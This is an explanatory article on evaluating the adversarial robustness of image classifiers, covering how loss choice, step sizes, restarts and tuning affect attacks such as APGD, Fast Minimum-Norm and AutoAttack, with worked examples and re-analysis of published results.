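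APGD is among the best attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and Scionis and colleagues wanted its strength without the repeated runs. Their 2026 variant, APGDmin, adapts the radius for each image within a single run. It takes its first radius from the same linear estimate as Fast Minimum-Norm. After an error, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest distance found so far, and otherwise it expands the radius. The size of these changes follows a cosine decay.

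The step size is proportional to the radius, so if the radius falls by 5%, the step does too. The attack keeps APGD's checkpoints, at which it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example so far. It also keeps APGD's sparse steps and exact projection within the pixel limits under ℓ1.

The attack still depends on its starting point even when the radius changes. On the margin 1 − u − v², APGDmin would follow the gradient from the original image to (1, 0), like the other attacks. If it starts at v = 0.1, the gradient has a component along v, and the search can move towards the closer error.

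Scionis and colleagues therefore run most of their attacks from five random starting points as well as from the original image. They also direct runs at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, because the gradient at the original image may not lead to the class of the nearest error. Any wrong label that such a run finds counts, even if it isn't the targeted class.

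## Why does an attack's configuration change the robustness it reports?

Anyone who runs one of these attacks must choose a loss function, step size, number of steps, starting point and a few other settings, or accept the defaults in someone else's code. These choices affect how close the search comes to the model's true minimum distances, but not the distances themselves, so a bad configuration makes the model look more robust than it is.

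### Three loss functions

The predicted label has no useful gradient, so the attack follows the gradient of a loss. Write z1, z2 and so on for the logits, y for the right class, and py for the probability that softmax gives it. Attackers mostly use one of three losses, and try to make it as large as possible:

- Cross-entropy: −log py = −zy + log(Σ e^zi), where the sum runs over all classes.
- Logit difference: (largest wrong logit) − zy. This is the margin with its sign reversed.
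- Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): the logit difference divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced the ratio along with APGD and AutoAttack. They designed it to fix a weakness of cross-entropy, which shows up in the gradient:

(py − 1)·∇zy + Σ pi·∇zi, with the sum over the wrong classes

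When the model is almost certain of the right class, py is close to 1 and every other pi is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. A model can reach this state just by using larger logits. Suppose a three-class model gives an image the logits 4, 2 and 1, with the right class first, and someone multiplies all logits by 100:

| | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 400, 200, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right class | 0.844 | 1, to more than 80 decimal places |
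| Cross-entropy | 0.170 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Weight on ∇zy in its gradient | −0.156 | about −10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Logit difference | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to exactly zero. Under ℓ∞, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it could still move with a tiny gradient, but it stays where it is when the gradient is zero. The multiplication hasn't changed the label of any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before.

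The logit difference still has a gradient, now 100 times longer, while the ratio doesn't change. The longer gradient doesn't affect an attack that normalises it, but it does affect a penalty method. For the two-pixel linear classifier, the smallest penalty weight c that reaches the boundary would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008.

Croce and Hein found the cross-entropy problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the robustness estimate much more accurate. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme case with defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the network's last layer. APGD measured 99% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss.

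DLR also has a weakness, because its denominator can become extremely small. Pintor and colleagues tested a classifier with an extra class for rejecting suspicious inputs. The classifier gave nearly equal scores to all classes on inputs unlike its training data. Its robust accuracy under APGD was 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein ran APGD with three different losses on 43 models with ℓ∞ defences. The average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit difference and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the logit difference did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. For ℓ2 defences, the choice of loss made little difference.

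### Step size, number of steps and gradient length

Suppose an ℓ∞ attack has a budget of 8/255 and takes ten steps of 0.5/255. No pixel can move by more than 5/255, so the attack can't use its whole budget. Long steps cause a different problem. If the closest error requires moving a pixel by 3/255 and every step is 2/255 long, the pixel moves back and forth between 2/255 and 4/255. The attack returns 4/255 no matter how long it runs. With steps of 1/255, it could reach 3/255.

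Attacks therefore tend to start with long steps and shorten them. Fast Minimum-Norm follows a fixed cosine schedule, whereas APGD adjusts its step size during the run. It starts with a step of 2ε and, in a run of 100 steps, checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

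Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD: three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, and on 35 with DLR. The best fixed step size varied from model to model, so one copied from an earlier paper may well be a bad choice. In longer runs with a fixed step, the loss soon levelled off unless the step was extremely small, and even then it ended up no better. Running an attack for 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence of a thorough search.

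Running an attack for too few steps can greatly overstate robustness. One defence, an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, was originally tested with ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues measured 48% robust accuracy when they reproduced that test, and zero when they used 100 steps.

If an attack multiplies the raw gradient by the step size, a very short gradient barely changes the image. With a gradient of length 0.000001 and a step size of 0.03, the image moves by 0.00000003. Attackers avoid this by dividing the gradient by its length or, under ℓ∞, by taking its signs. Pintor and colleagues repeated another test in which PGD had used 50 steps and raw gradients, and the defence had kept 77% robust accuracy. When they used 100 steps and normalised gradients, it kept 1%.

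These settings also interact, since a step size that works well for one loss may work badly for another. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) automatically chooses the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule of Fast Minimum-Norm for each model.

### Starting points, targets and the returned point

Random restarts can help when a search that starts at the original image gets stuck, but each restart uses passes through the model, so if the number of passes is fixed, more restarts mean shorter runs.

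The attacker also chooses between untargeted and targeted search. An untargeted attack on the logit difference pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if another class is closer. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong class.

In *Imbalanced gradients*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran untargeted and targeted versions of one attack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on all of them. The gap was 0.2 points for a model with standard adversarial training and 7.5 points for Adv-Interp, a model trained on perturbed images with perturbed labels. Some of this gap may come from extra computation, because the targeted version runs separately for each of the nine wrong classes.

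Finally, the code has to return the best point of the run, because the model may classify the last one correctly. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point. On one defence with random input transformations, the attack found misclassified points for 33% of the images and then discarded them. The same mistake in a minimum-norm attack could also make it return a misclassified point farther from the original image than the closest one it found.

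### Six checks for a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned failures like these into six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair:

| Failure | Sign of it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Treat that part as the identity function when computing gradients |
| Gradients are noisy | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many random changes |
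| The code discards errors | The last point is not an error, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
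| The attack is stuck in a flat region | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The tester runs the first two checks on a few images before the attack, because the failures they detect would make a full run useless. The next three checks come after the attack, and the last is for attacks that still fail when the other checks have found no problem.

Fixing an attack's configuration can substantially lower the robustness it reports. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, produces very noisy gradients. Its original test measured 67% robust accuracy but triggered four warnings that the attack was failing. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points, returned the best point found and added steps, which lowered robust accuracy to 9%. Two warnings still appeared for some images, so 9% may be too high.

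They also ran APGD on six published robust models. In the last check, which used ten images per model, they put no limit on the perturbation, yet the attack failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five for each of the others. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The search certainly failed on those images, because the space of legal images contains examples of every class. But this doesn't show an error within the standard budget of 8/255, so we can't tell from it whether the published figures were too high, or by how much.

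Passing Pintor and colleagues' checks doesn't prove that an attack worked properly. They compare the checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues describe a failure that the usual checks can miss. An attack on the logit difference can succeed by lowering the correct logit or by raising a wrong one, and its gradient is the sum of the directions for these two changes. If the directions conflict, the attack follows the stronger one, even if it does not lead to a misclassification.

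Suppose an input has only one component, and raising it by a small amount h lowers the correct logit by 3h and the wrong logit by h. This narrows the gap between the logits by 2h, so the attack raises the component. But if the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck there. A misclassified input may lie in the other direction. Lowering the component widens the gap at first, because the correct logit rises faster than the wrong one. If the correct logit then levels off while the wrong one keeps rising, the wrong one eventually overtakes it.

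One cause is label smoothing, a training technique that gives every wrong class an equal share of the target probability. This tends to flatten the gradients of the wrong logits, so the correct logit dominates. Ma and colleagues trained an otherwise undefended network with label smoothing and measured 7.87% robust accuracy with PGD but 0.06% with their own attack.

That attack, Margin Decomposition, treats the two parts of the loss separately before combining them. In a run of 100 steps, it works as follows:

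1. For the first 20 steps, raise only the largest wrong logit. On every second restart, lower only the correct logit instead.
2. For the remaining 80 steps, raise the full logit difference from the point reached.

The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and decays to zero along a cosine curve. The long first steps help the attack leave flat regions.

Adv-Interp, whose training includes label smoothing, had 73.05% robust accuracy under PGD but 45.07% under Margin Decomposition. The model with standard adversarial training had 45.32% under PGD and 44.70% under Margin Decomposition. On 11 of 24 defences, Margin Decomposition gave an estimate more than one percentage point lower than the best of the other untargeted attacks.

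More computation doesn't fix the problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020), tests PGD on Adv-Interp with 100 restarts of 400 steps, or up to 40,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was still 70.70%, and adding momentum didn't help. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on every image, so the last of the six checks would not have detected the problem.

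Fast Adaptive Boundary did slightly better than Margin Decomposition on Adv-Interp, reducing robust accuracy to 43.96%. Ma and colleagues observed that its first few steps, which can exceed the budget, reduce the imbalance. Testing with a varied set of attacks is even more reliable. AutoAttack alone reduced the model's robust accuracy to 36.46%. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with versions of Margin Decomposition, the estimate changed by at most 0.4 points on each of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

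### The attack frontier and the optimality index

To compare attacks, a tester needs to know how close each one comes to the true minimum distances. Nobody knows those distances for a large network, so Cinà and colleagues use the best distances that any attack has found. For a pool of attacks A and an image x, the best known distance is

d*(x) = the smallest da(x) over all attacks a in A

where da(x) is the distance that attack a finds. The robustness curve drawn from these best distances is the attack frontier.

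An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Let ε0 be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, ρ(0) the model's ordinary accuracy, and Sa and S* the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier, both measured from 0 to ε0. The score is

(ρ(0)·ε0 − Sa) / (ρ(0)·ε0 − S*)

The product ρ(0)·ε0 is the area under the curve of an attack that finds no errors within ε0 except the images the model already misclassifies. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier scores 1. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality and its average over several models global optimality. Scionis and colleagues call the same formula the Attack Optimality Index.

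Take five images and two attacks, with distances in units of 1/255:

| | Distances found | Area up to 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0, 3, 7, 9, 14 | 6.2 | (9.6 − 6.2) / 3.8 = 0.89 |
| Attack B | 0, 6, 5, 10, 12 | 6.6 | (9.6 − 6.6) / 3.8 = 0.79 |
| Frontier | 0, 3, 5, 9, 12 | 5.8 | 1 |

Here ε0 is 12, and the model correctly classifies four of the five unperturbed images, so ρ(0)·ε0 is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The divisor is 9.6 − 5.8 = 3.8. Attack A's distance of 14 counts as 12 because the area stops at ε0.

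The index is an imperfect measure of an attack's quality because it depends on the pool of attacks and on the most robust image. A new attack that finds shorter distances can lower the other attacks' scores, and an attack can score 1 without finding the true minimum. If both attacks had found a distance of 100 for the last image, attack A's score would rise from 0.89 to 0.99, even though its distance for the third image would still exceed the shortest known distance by the same amount.

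### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench applies this score to existing code. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran them, mostly with default settings, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use a combined total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

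The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts these passes and records the best adversarial example found, so an attack's score doesn't suffer if it returns its last point instead of its best one. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients. To get distances from fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches over perturbation budgets in ten runs, which share the 2,000 passes.

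Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one. These starts use up the allowed passes through the model at the larger perturbation budgets, so the search ends before it can try smaller ones. A tester with no limit on passes might not see this gap.

On ImageNet, the original implementation of APGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for the version in a library called AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. AdvLib is also the only library that lets a fixed-budget attack use a separate budget for each image, which may also have contributed to the gap.

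These percentages are optimality scores, not robust accuracies. A score of 36% means the attack's distances were generally far too long, but it doesn't measure the effect on robust accuracy at 4/255.

Some attack code was broken. The Foolbox version of Brendel–Bethge, an attack that did well in the tuned comparisons described earlier, found misclassified inputs for only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1 and ℓ2, even with no limit on distance. The attack's original code crashed if any image in the batch lacked a misclassified starting point.

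The highest scores on CIFAR-10 went to σ-zero under ℓ0 (98.4%), primal-dual proximal gradient descent under ℓ1 (93.2%), DDN under ℓ2 (92.9%) and the targeted version of APGD under ℓ∞ (97.6%). Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or project it to a fixed size, and none uses a fixed step size. Only some use momentum or the optimiser Adam. This comparison of complete attacks does not isolate the effect of each component, but the pattern fits the failures that Pintor and colleagues repaired by hand. No attack scored 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed some closer misclassified inputs that other attacks found.

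## How much measured robustness is lost when the attack is tuned?

The best settings for an attack differ from model to model, so Mura and colleagues tuned Fast Minimum-Norm separately for each of 12 adversarially trained models. Tuning lowered the measured robust accuracy by about two to four points. The tuned attack mostly beat APGD by less than one point, and it did slightly worse than APGD on two models.

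### Twelve versions of one attack

Fast Minimum-Norm alternates between adjusting a radius and taking a gradient step within it. Mura and colleagues made three parts of the gradient step interchangeable:

- The loss is the logit difference, cross-entropy or DLR.
- The optimiser, which turns gradients into steps, is plain gradient descent, Adam or AdaMax. Adam and AdaMax scale each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradients.
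- The schedule shortens the steps, either along a cosine curve or whenever the loss stops improving.

Adam and AdaMax adapt their own step sizes, so only gradient descent needs a schedule. This leaves four pairings of optimiser and schedule, which combine with three losses to give 12 configurations.

Each configuration also has hyperparameters to set. Gradient descent with the cosine schedule has four: the initial step size (from 8/255 to 10), the momentum (how much of the previous step to carry over), the weight decay (how strongly to shrink the perturbation towards zero) and the dampening (how much to scale down each new gradient).

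Mura and colleagues changed two other parts of the attack. Under ℓ∞, the step now uses only the signs of the gradient, so it changes every pixel by the same amount. The radius starts unlimited, whereas the original attack starts it at a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. In their preliminary experiments, that estimate saved some passes early in the run but hardly affected the final result.

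### Searching for good settings

Trying five values for each of four numbers would take 625 runs of the attack. Mura and colleagues used 32 runs per configuration, with a method called Bayesian optimisation:

1. Run the attack with eight quasi-random settings, spread over the allowed ranges, and record the median distance each one gives.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the median distance for untried settings.
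3. Use the predictions to choose the next setting, run the attack with it and add the result to the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all 32 runs are used up, then keep the setting with the smallest median.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which represents many smooth curves that fit the results so far. At any untried setting, the average of these curves is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. The curves lie close together near settings the search has tried and spread apart further away.

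The search next tries the setting with the largest expected improvement, which depends on both the predicted median and its uncertainty. Suppose the best median so far is 12.1/255. Setting A will almost certainly give 12.0, an improvement of 0.1. Setting B is equally likely to give 11.5 or 13.1. B's average is worse than the current best, but it has an even chance of improving on it by 0.6. Its expected improvement is therefore 0.3, so the search tries B next. Mura and colleagues used a version of this rule that also allows for noise in the measured medians.

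The tuning target was the median distance, because a few extreme distances can distort the mean. Tuning used 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The 12 configurations were then ranked by median distance, and the best ones were tested on another 1,000 images from each dataset. All the experiments used the ℓ∞ norm.

### Robust accuracy before and after tuning

Nine of the models classify CIFAR-10 images, and three classify ImageNet images. The table gives their robust accuracy at the standard budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mura and colleagues reported the three top-ranked configurations for CIFAR-10 but only the top-ranked one for ImageNet.

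| Model | Untuned attack | Better of two APGD runs | Top-ranked tuned version | Best of three tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
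| CIFAR-10, 7 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 10 | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% | – |
| ImageNet, 11 | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% | – |
| ImageNet, 12 | 61.4% | 59.4% | 58.8% | – |

On CIFAR-10, measured robustness is 2.1 to 3.9 points lower with the best tuned version of the attack than with the untuned one, and 2.9 points lower on average. On ImageNet, it is 1.9 to 2.6 points lower.

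A 2.7-point drop in accuracy corresponds to distances only about half a brightness step (1/255) shorter. Under the tuned attack, model 1's accuracy falls from about 72% at 8/255 to 50% at roughly 12/255, or about five points per step.

The untuned attack may have been weaker than necessary because its initial step size was 1. When Pintor and colleagues tested Fast Minimum-Norm on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ in 2021, they used 10, 100 and 1,000, because the original attack fixes the ℓ2 length of its step. A step of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 components moves each by only about 4.6/255, and in practice components with small gradients move much less. A longer step, once clipped to the radius, moves nearly every component by the full radius. On ImageNet, however, Pintor and colleagues tried initial step sizes from 0.1 to 8, so 1 isn't an unreasonable choice. Some of the two to four points may still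 come from the initial step size.

On CIFAR-10, much of the benefit of tuning probably came from changing the loss function. The DLR loss appears in all nine top-ranked configurations and in 22 of the 27 top-three places. Gradient descent with the cosine schedule and DLR ranked first on six of the nine models and in the top three on all nine. This configuration is close to the original attack with a different loss function, so it's a sensible starting point for a tester who has no time to tune.

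On ImageNet models 10 and 12, the top-ranked configuration uses the same loss, optimiser and schedule as the untuned attack. It still lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 and 2.6 points, so the gain on these models must come from the tuned numerical settings and the changes to the step and starting radius.

The best settings varied widely between models. For gradient descent with the cosine schedule and DLR loss, the chosen step size ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the nine CIFAR-10 models. On model 12, the step size, momentum and dampening all reached the upper limits of their allowed ranges, and on model 4 the step size reached its lower limit, so better settings may lie outside those ranges.

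### Did the tuned attack beat APGD?

Mura and colleagues say their attack outperforms APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. The table supports this count only if one picks the best of the three tuned versions for each model after seeing the test results. With that choice, the tuned attack ranges from 1.4 points better than APGD to 0.2 points worse. The top-ranked version alone beats APGD on four models, ties on one and does worse on four.

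With 1,000 test images, 0.1 points is one image. Over all nine models, the top-ranked version found errors for 17 more images than APGD did, out of 9,000 attempts, and the best of three found 38 more. Model 9 accounts for 14 of the additional images in each case.

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because it uses only the top-ranked version, which beats APGD by 0.5 to 1.1 points on all three models.

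Mura and colleagues also ran APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and DLR, and used the better result for comparison. The choice of loss can matter as much as tuning. On model 8, APGD measured 65.1% robustness with cross-entropy and 61.6% with DLR. The untuned Fast Minimum-Norm attack measured 63.9%, which made it stronger than APGD with cross-entropy.

Mura and colleagues ran APGD without restarts. They also switched off its initial gradient averaging so that all attacks would start from the same point. They left out the full AutoAttack, arguing that comparing four attacks with one would be unfair. These rules are reasonable for comparing two search methods, but a leaderboard figure comes from the full AutoAttack.

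Someone who only wants to know how robust a model is can ignore which attack performs best. An error still counts if the tester used the test images to choose the configuration that found it, so the best estimate would combine every tuned version and both APGD runs.

Ranking by median did not reliably pick the best version of the attack for the standard budget of 8/255. The top-ranked version gave the lowest test accuracy of the three, or tied for it, on only five of the nine models. The medians are about 11/255 to 13/255, and a setting that shortens distances in that range may not be the best one for images whose distances are close to 8/255. A tester who cares about one budget could instead tune the attack to minimize accuracy at that budget.

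### Tuned attack and published figures

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, allows a rough comparison with the leaderboard. It lists AutoAttack results for the same nine CIFAR-10 models, rounded to whole percentages, ranging from 71% for model 1 to 59% for model 9.

All nine leaderboard figures are lower than the best tuned result for the same model in the table above, by 0.3 to 2.2 points and about one point on average. The two sets of figures come from different images, so a gap of a few tenths means little for any one model. But the tuned results give no sign that the leaderboard figures are inflated. A tester who used only the tuned attack would probably have reported slightly higher robustness than the leaderboard did.

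The tuned attack confirms that these models misclassify images close to the original inputs. Even model 1, the most robust of the nine at a budget of 8/255, misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images within that budget.

### Medians that do not fit

The smallest median distances found by tuning the attack range from 11.1/255 to 13.2/255 on the CIFAR-10 models. These are consistent with the table, because a median above 8/255 means that the attack fails on more than half the images at 8/255.

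Two of the three ImageNet models, 11 and 12, fail the same check. The medians of the top-ranked versions are 4.1/255 for model 10, 3.2/255 for model 11 and 3.6/255 for model 12. If the median is below 4/255, at least half the images have errors within that budget, so robust accuracy can't exceed 50%. But the reported robust accuracy at 4/255 is 60.0% for model 11 and 58.8% for model 12.

The medians come from the tuning images and the accuracies from the test images. No single run on one set of images could produce both numbers, but both could be correct if the tuning images were much easier to attack. Mura and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 tuning set as 32 batches of 128 images, and each configuration had 32 trials. If every trial used a new batch, the search may have widened the discrepancy, because the smallest median would partly reflect which batch was easiest.

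The results for Model 9 give some support to this explanation. Its best median in tuning was 11.1/255, but the tuned attack's median was 13.5/255 in a separate timing experiment on 128 images. With so few images, a median can easily shift by that much by chance. The robust accuracies, which come from 1,000 separate images, are more trustworthy, and the medians are best read as rough distances.

### What tuning costs

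Mura and colleagues timed the search with 200 attack steps on a batch of 128 images. One run of the attack took 7.5 seconds, so 32 runs should take about 239 seconds. The whole search took 263 seconds, so running the attack took up nearly all of the time and choosing the settings added only about 23 seconds.

At that speed, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 53 minutes per model. It requires roughly 49,000 attacks on single images, compared with 1,000 for one run over the test set. Tuning time doesn't grow with the number of test images, so it is a smaller share of the total time in a large evaluation.

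On model 9 with cross-entropy, the tuned attack took 4.8 seconds for 128 images, while a binary search over APGD budgets took 18.2 seconds for five rounds. These times exclude tuning. If tuning one configuration takes 263 seconds and each batch then saves about 13 seconds, the time saved makes up for the tuning after about 20 batches, or 2,500 images.

The median distances were 0.053 for the tuned attack and 0.054 for the binary search. Five rounds of binary search starting from a range of 32/255 can only measure a distance to within 1/255, or about 0.004, so the difference of 0.001 doesn't show that either attack is stronger.

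### How bad a configuration can get

The gains from tuning look modest partly because the untuned attack was already working. Floris and colleagues show the effect of tuning when the untuned attack does not work. They combined two losses, two optimisers and four schedules, and tuned each combination on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a different search method.

Every configuration with the logit difference gave an average robust accuracy between 64% and 68% over the nine models. With cross-entropy, the averages ranged from 83% to 96%. The worst configuration for each model gave a robust accuracy of 92% to 100%, which is 29 to 35 points higher than AutoAttack gave.

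Cross-entropy alone can't explain the failure. Model 5's measured robustness was 86% under the 2023 version of the attack with gradient descent, a cosine schedule and cross-entropy, but 65.8% under a configuration with the same three parts in the 2024 study. Mura and colleagues had changed how the attack scales its gradients, the ranges of the settings and the search method, and any of these changes could explain the difference. Naming the loss is therefore not enough to reproduce an attack.

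Small differences in the 2023 results mean little. Every robust accuracy for the individual configurations is a multiple of 2%, which is what a test on 50 images would give. Model 7 had 56% robust accuracy under one configuration and 63% under AutoAttack, a gap of three or four images if the test used 50 images. Floris and colleagues also ran two configurations on 1,000 images and describe the results as comparable with AutoAttack's. The failures with cross-entropy are much too large for the small sample to explain.

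### One setting per image or one for all

A tester can also choose settings separately for each image. In the 2021 comparison described earlier, Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best run. They also reported medians for the single setting that worked best over the whole dataset.

On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, the results were:

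| Attack | Norm | Median, best run per image | Median, one setting for all | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Minimum-Norm | ℓ∞ | 0.032 | 0.034 | 6% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | ℓ∞ | 0.033 | 0.038 | 15% |
| Brendel–Bethge | ℓ∞ | 0.032 | 0.044 | 38% |
| DDN | ℓ2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | ℓ2 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 10% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | ℓ2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 17% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 28% |
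| Brendel–Bethge | ℓ2 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | ℓ0 | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| Brendel–Bethge | ℓ0 | 8 | 28 | 250% |

The ranking of the attacks depends on how they were tuned. When each attack's best run is chosen for each image, Brendel–Bethge matches Fast Minimum-Norm under ℓ∞ and is second to it under ℓ2. When each attack uses one setting for all images, Brendel–Bethge is last under ℓ∞ and tied for last under ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues conclude that Fast Minimum-Norm is less sensitive to its settings than most other attacks. DDN is even less sensitive under ℓ2, where it slightly beats Fast Minimum-Norm when each uses one setting for all images.

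Some of this difference comes from running the attack more times rather than from better settings. For each image, the Fast Minimum-Norm result is the best of 12 runs, which combine two rates for changing the radius, three step sizes and two starting points. Even with identical settings, 12 runs from different starting points would find some shorter distances than one run. Taking the best run per image also requires 12 times as much computation as a single run. Pintor and colleagues call this approach fairer for comparing attacks but less practical.

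For the seven models in these experiments, robust accuracy mostly agreed with existing evaluations. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained under ℓ2. Its claimed robust accuracy was 67.9% at a budget of 0.5, which the best earlier evaluation had reduced to 66.4%. Fast Minimum-Norm reduced it to 65.5% on 1,000 images, 2.4 points below the claim but only 0.9 points below the best earlier result.

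### More runs instead of tuning

By 2026, some of the same researchers had turned from tuning one attack to combining several. Scionis and colleagues ran nearly all their attacks with default settings and relied on restarts and targeted runs instead. Random restarts took up 8,700 of the 12,000 passes per image in their largest ℓ∞ combination, while Fast Minimum-Norm had a single run of 1,000.

The combination was built on 17 models and tested on 13 others. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points higher under the combination than under AutoAttack, so the combination was a slightly weaker test. Increasing the allowance from 4,000 to 12,000 passes did not change the estimate for seven of the models and lowered it by at most 0.6 points for the rest.

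Using less computation than AutoAttack has a similarly small effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened AutoAttack that omits Fast Adaptive Boundary and takes fewer steps. The resulting robust accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's because the shorter search failed on some borderline images.

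## Does the standard test miss errors that minimum-norm attacks find?

The leaderboard figures for robust accuracy come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which is a minimum-norm attack. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with larger combinations of minimum-norm attacks. When they tested a model under a norm it was trained to resist, the largest combinations lowered its measured robust accuracy by at most one point more than AutoAttack did, and often by slightly less. Under other norms, the difference reached 4.8 points.

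### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack needs only a model, a norm and a budget. It then runs four attacks in order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, also for 100 steps towards each of those nine classes.
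4. Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 attempts.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust if it survives all four.

APGD shortens its steps as it runs, so it explores widely at first and then refines what it has found. With a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16/255. If all eight progress checks halve it, the last step is a sixteenth of 1/255. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, so the long early steps don't change direction too abruptly.

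The targeted runs need a small change to DLR's divisor, the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the target class had the third-largest logit, the numerator would equal the divisor, and the loss would stay at −1 with no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore replace the third-largest logit in the divisor with the average of the third and fourth. For an image with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the loss for the third class is then −3/3.5, or about −0.86, and it can rise as the attack makes progress.

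Fast Adaptive Boundary searches for the misclassified input closest to the original, and AutoAttack counts it as a successful attack if its distance is ε or less. Croce and Hein included Fast Adaptive Boundary partly because it still works on some models with gradient masking.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that uses only the model's output scores. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. The attack changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if it improves the loss. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, and the perturbation uses nearly the whole budget at every step.

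### The first large re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other deterministic model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

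No single attack was reliable on every model:

| Attack used alone | Deterministic models with a figure below the published one | Largest gap to the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
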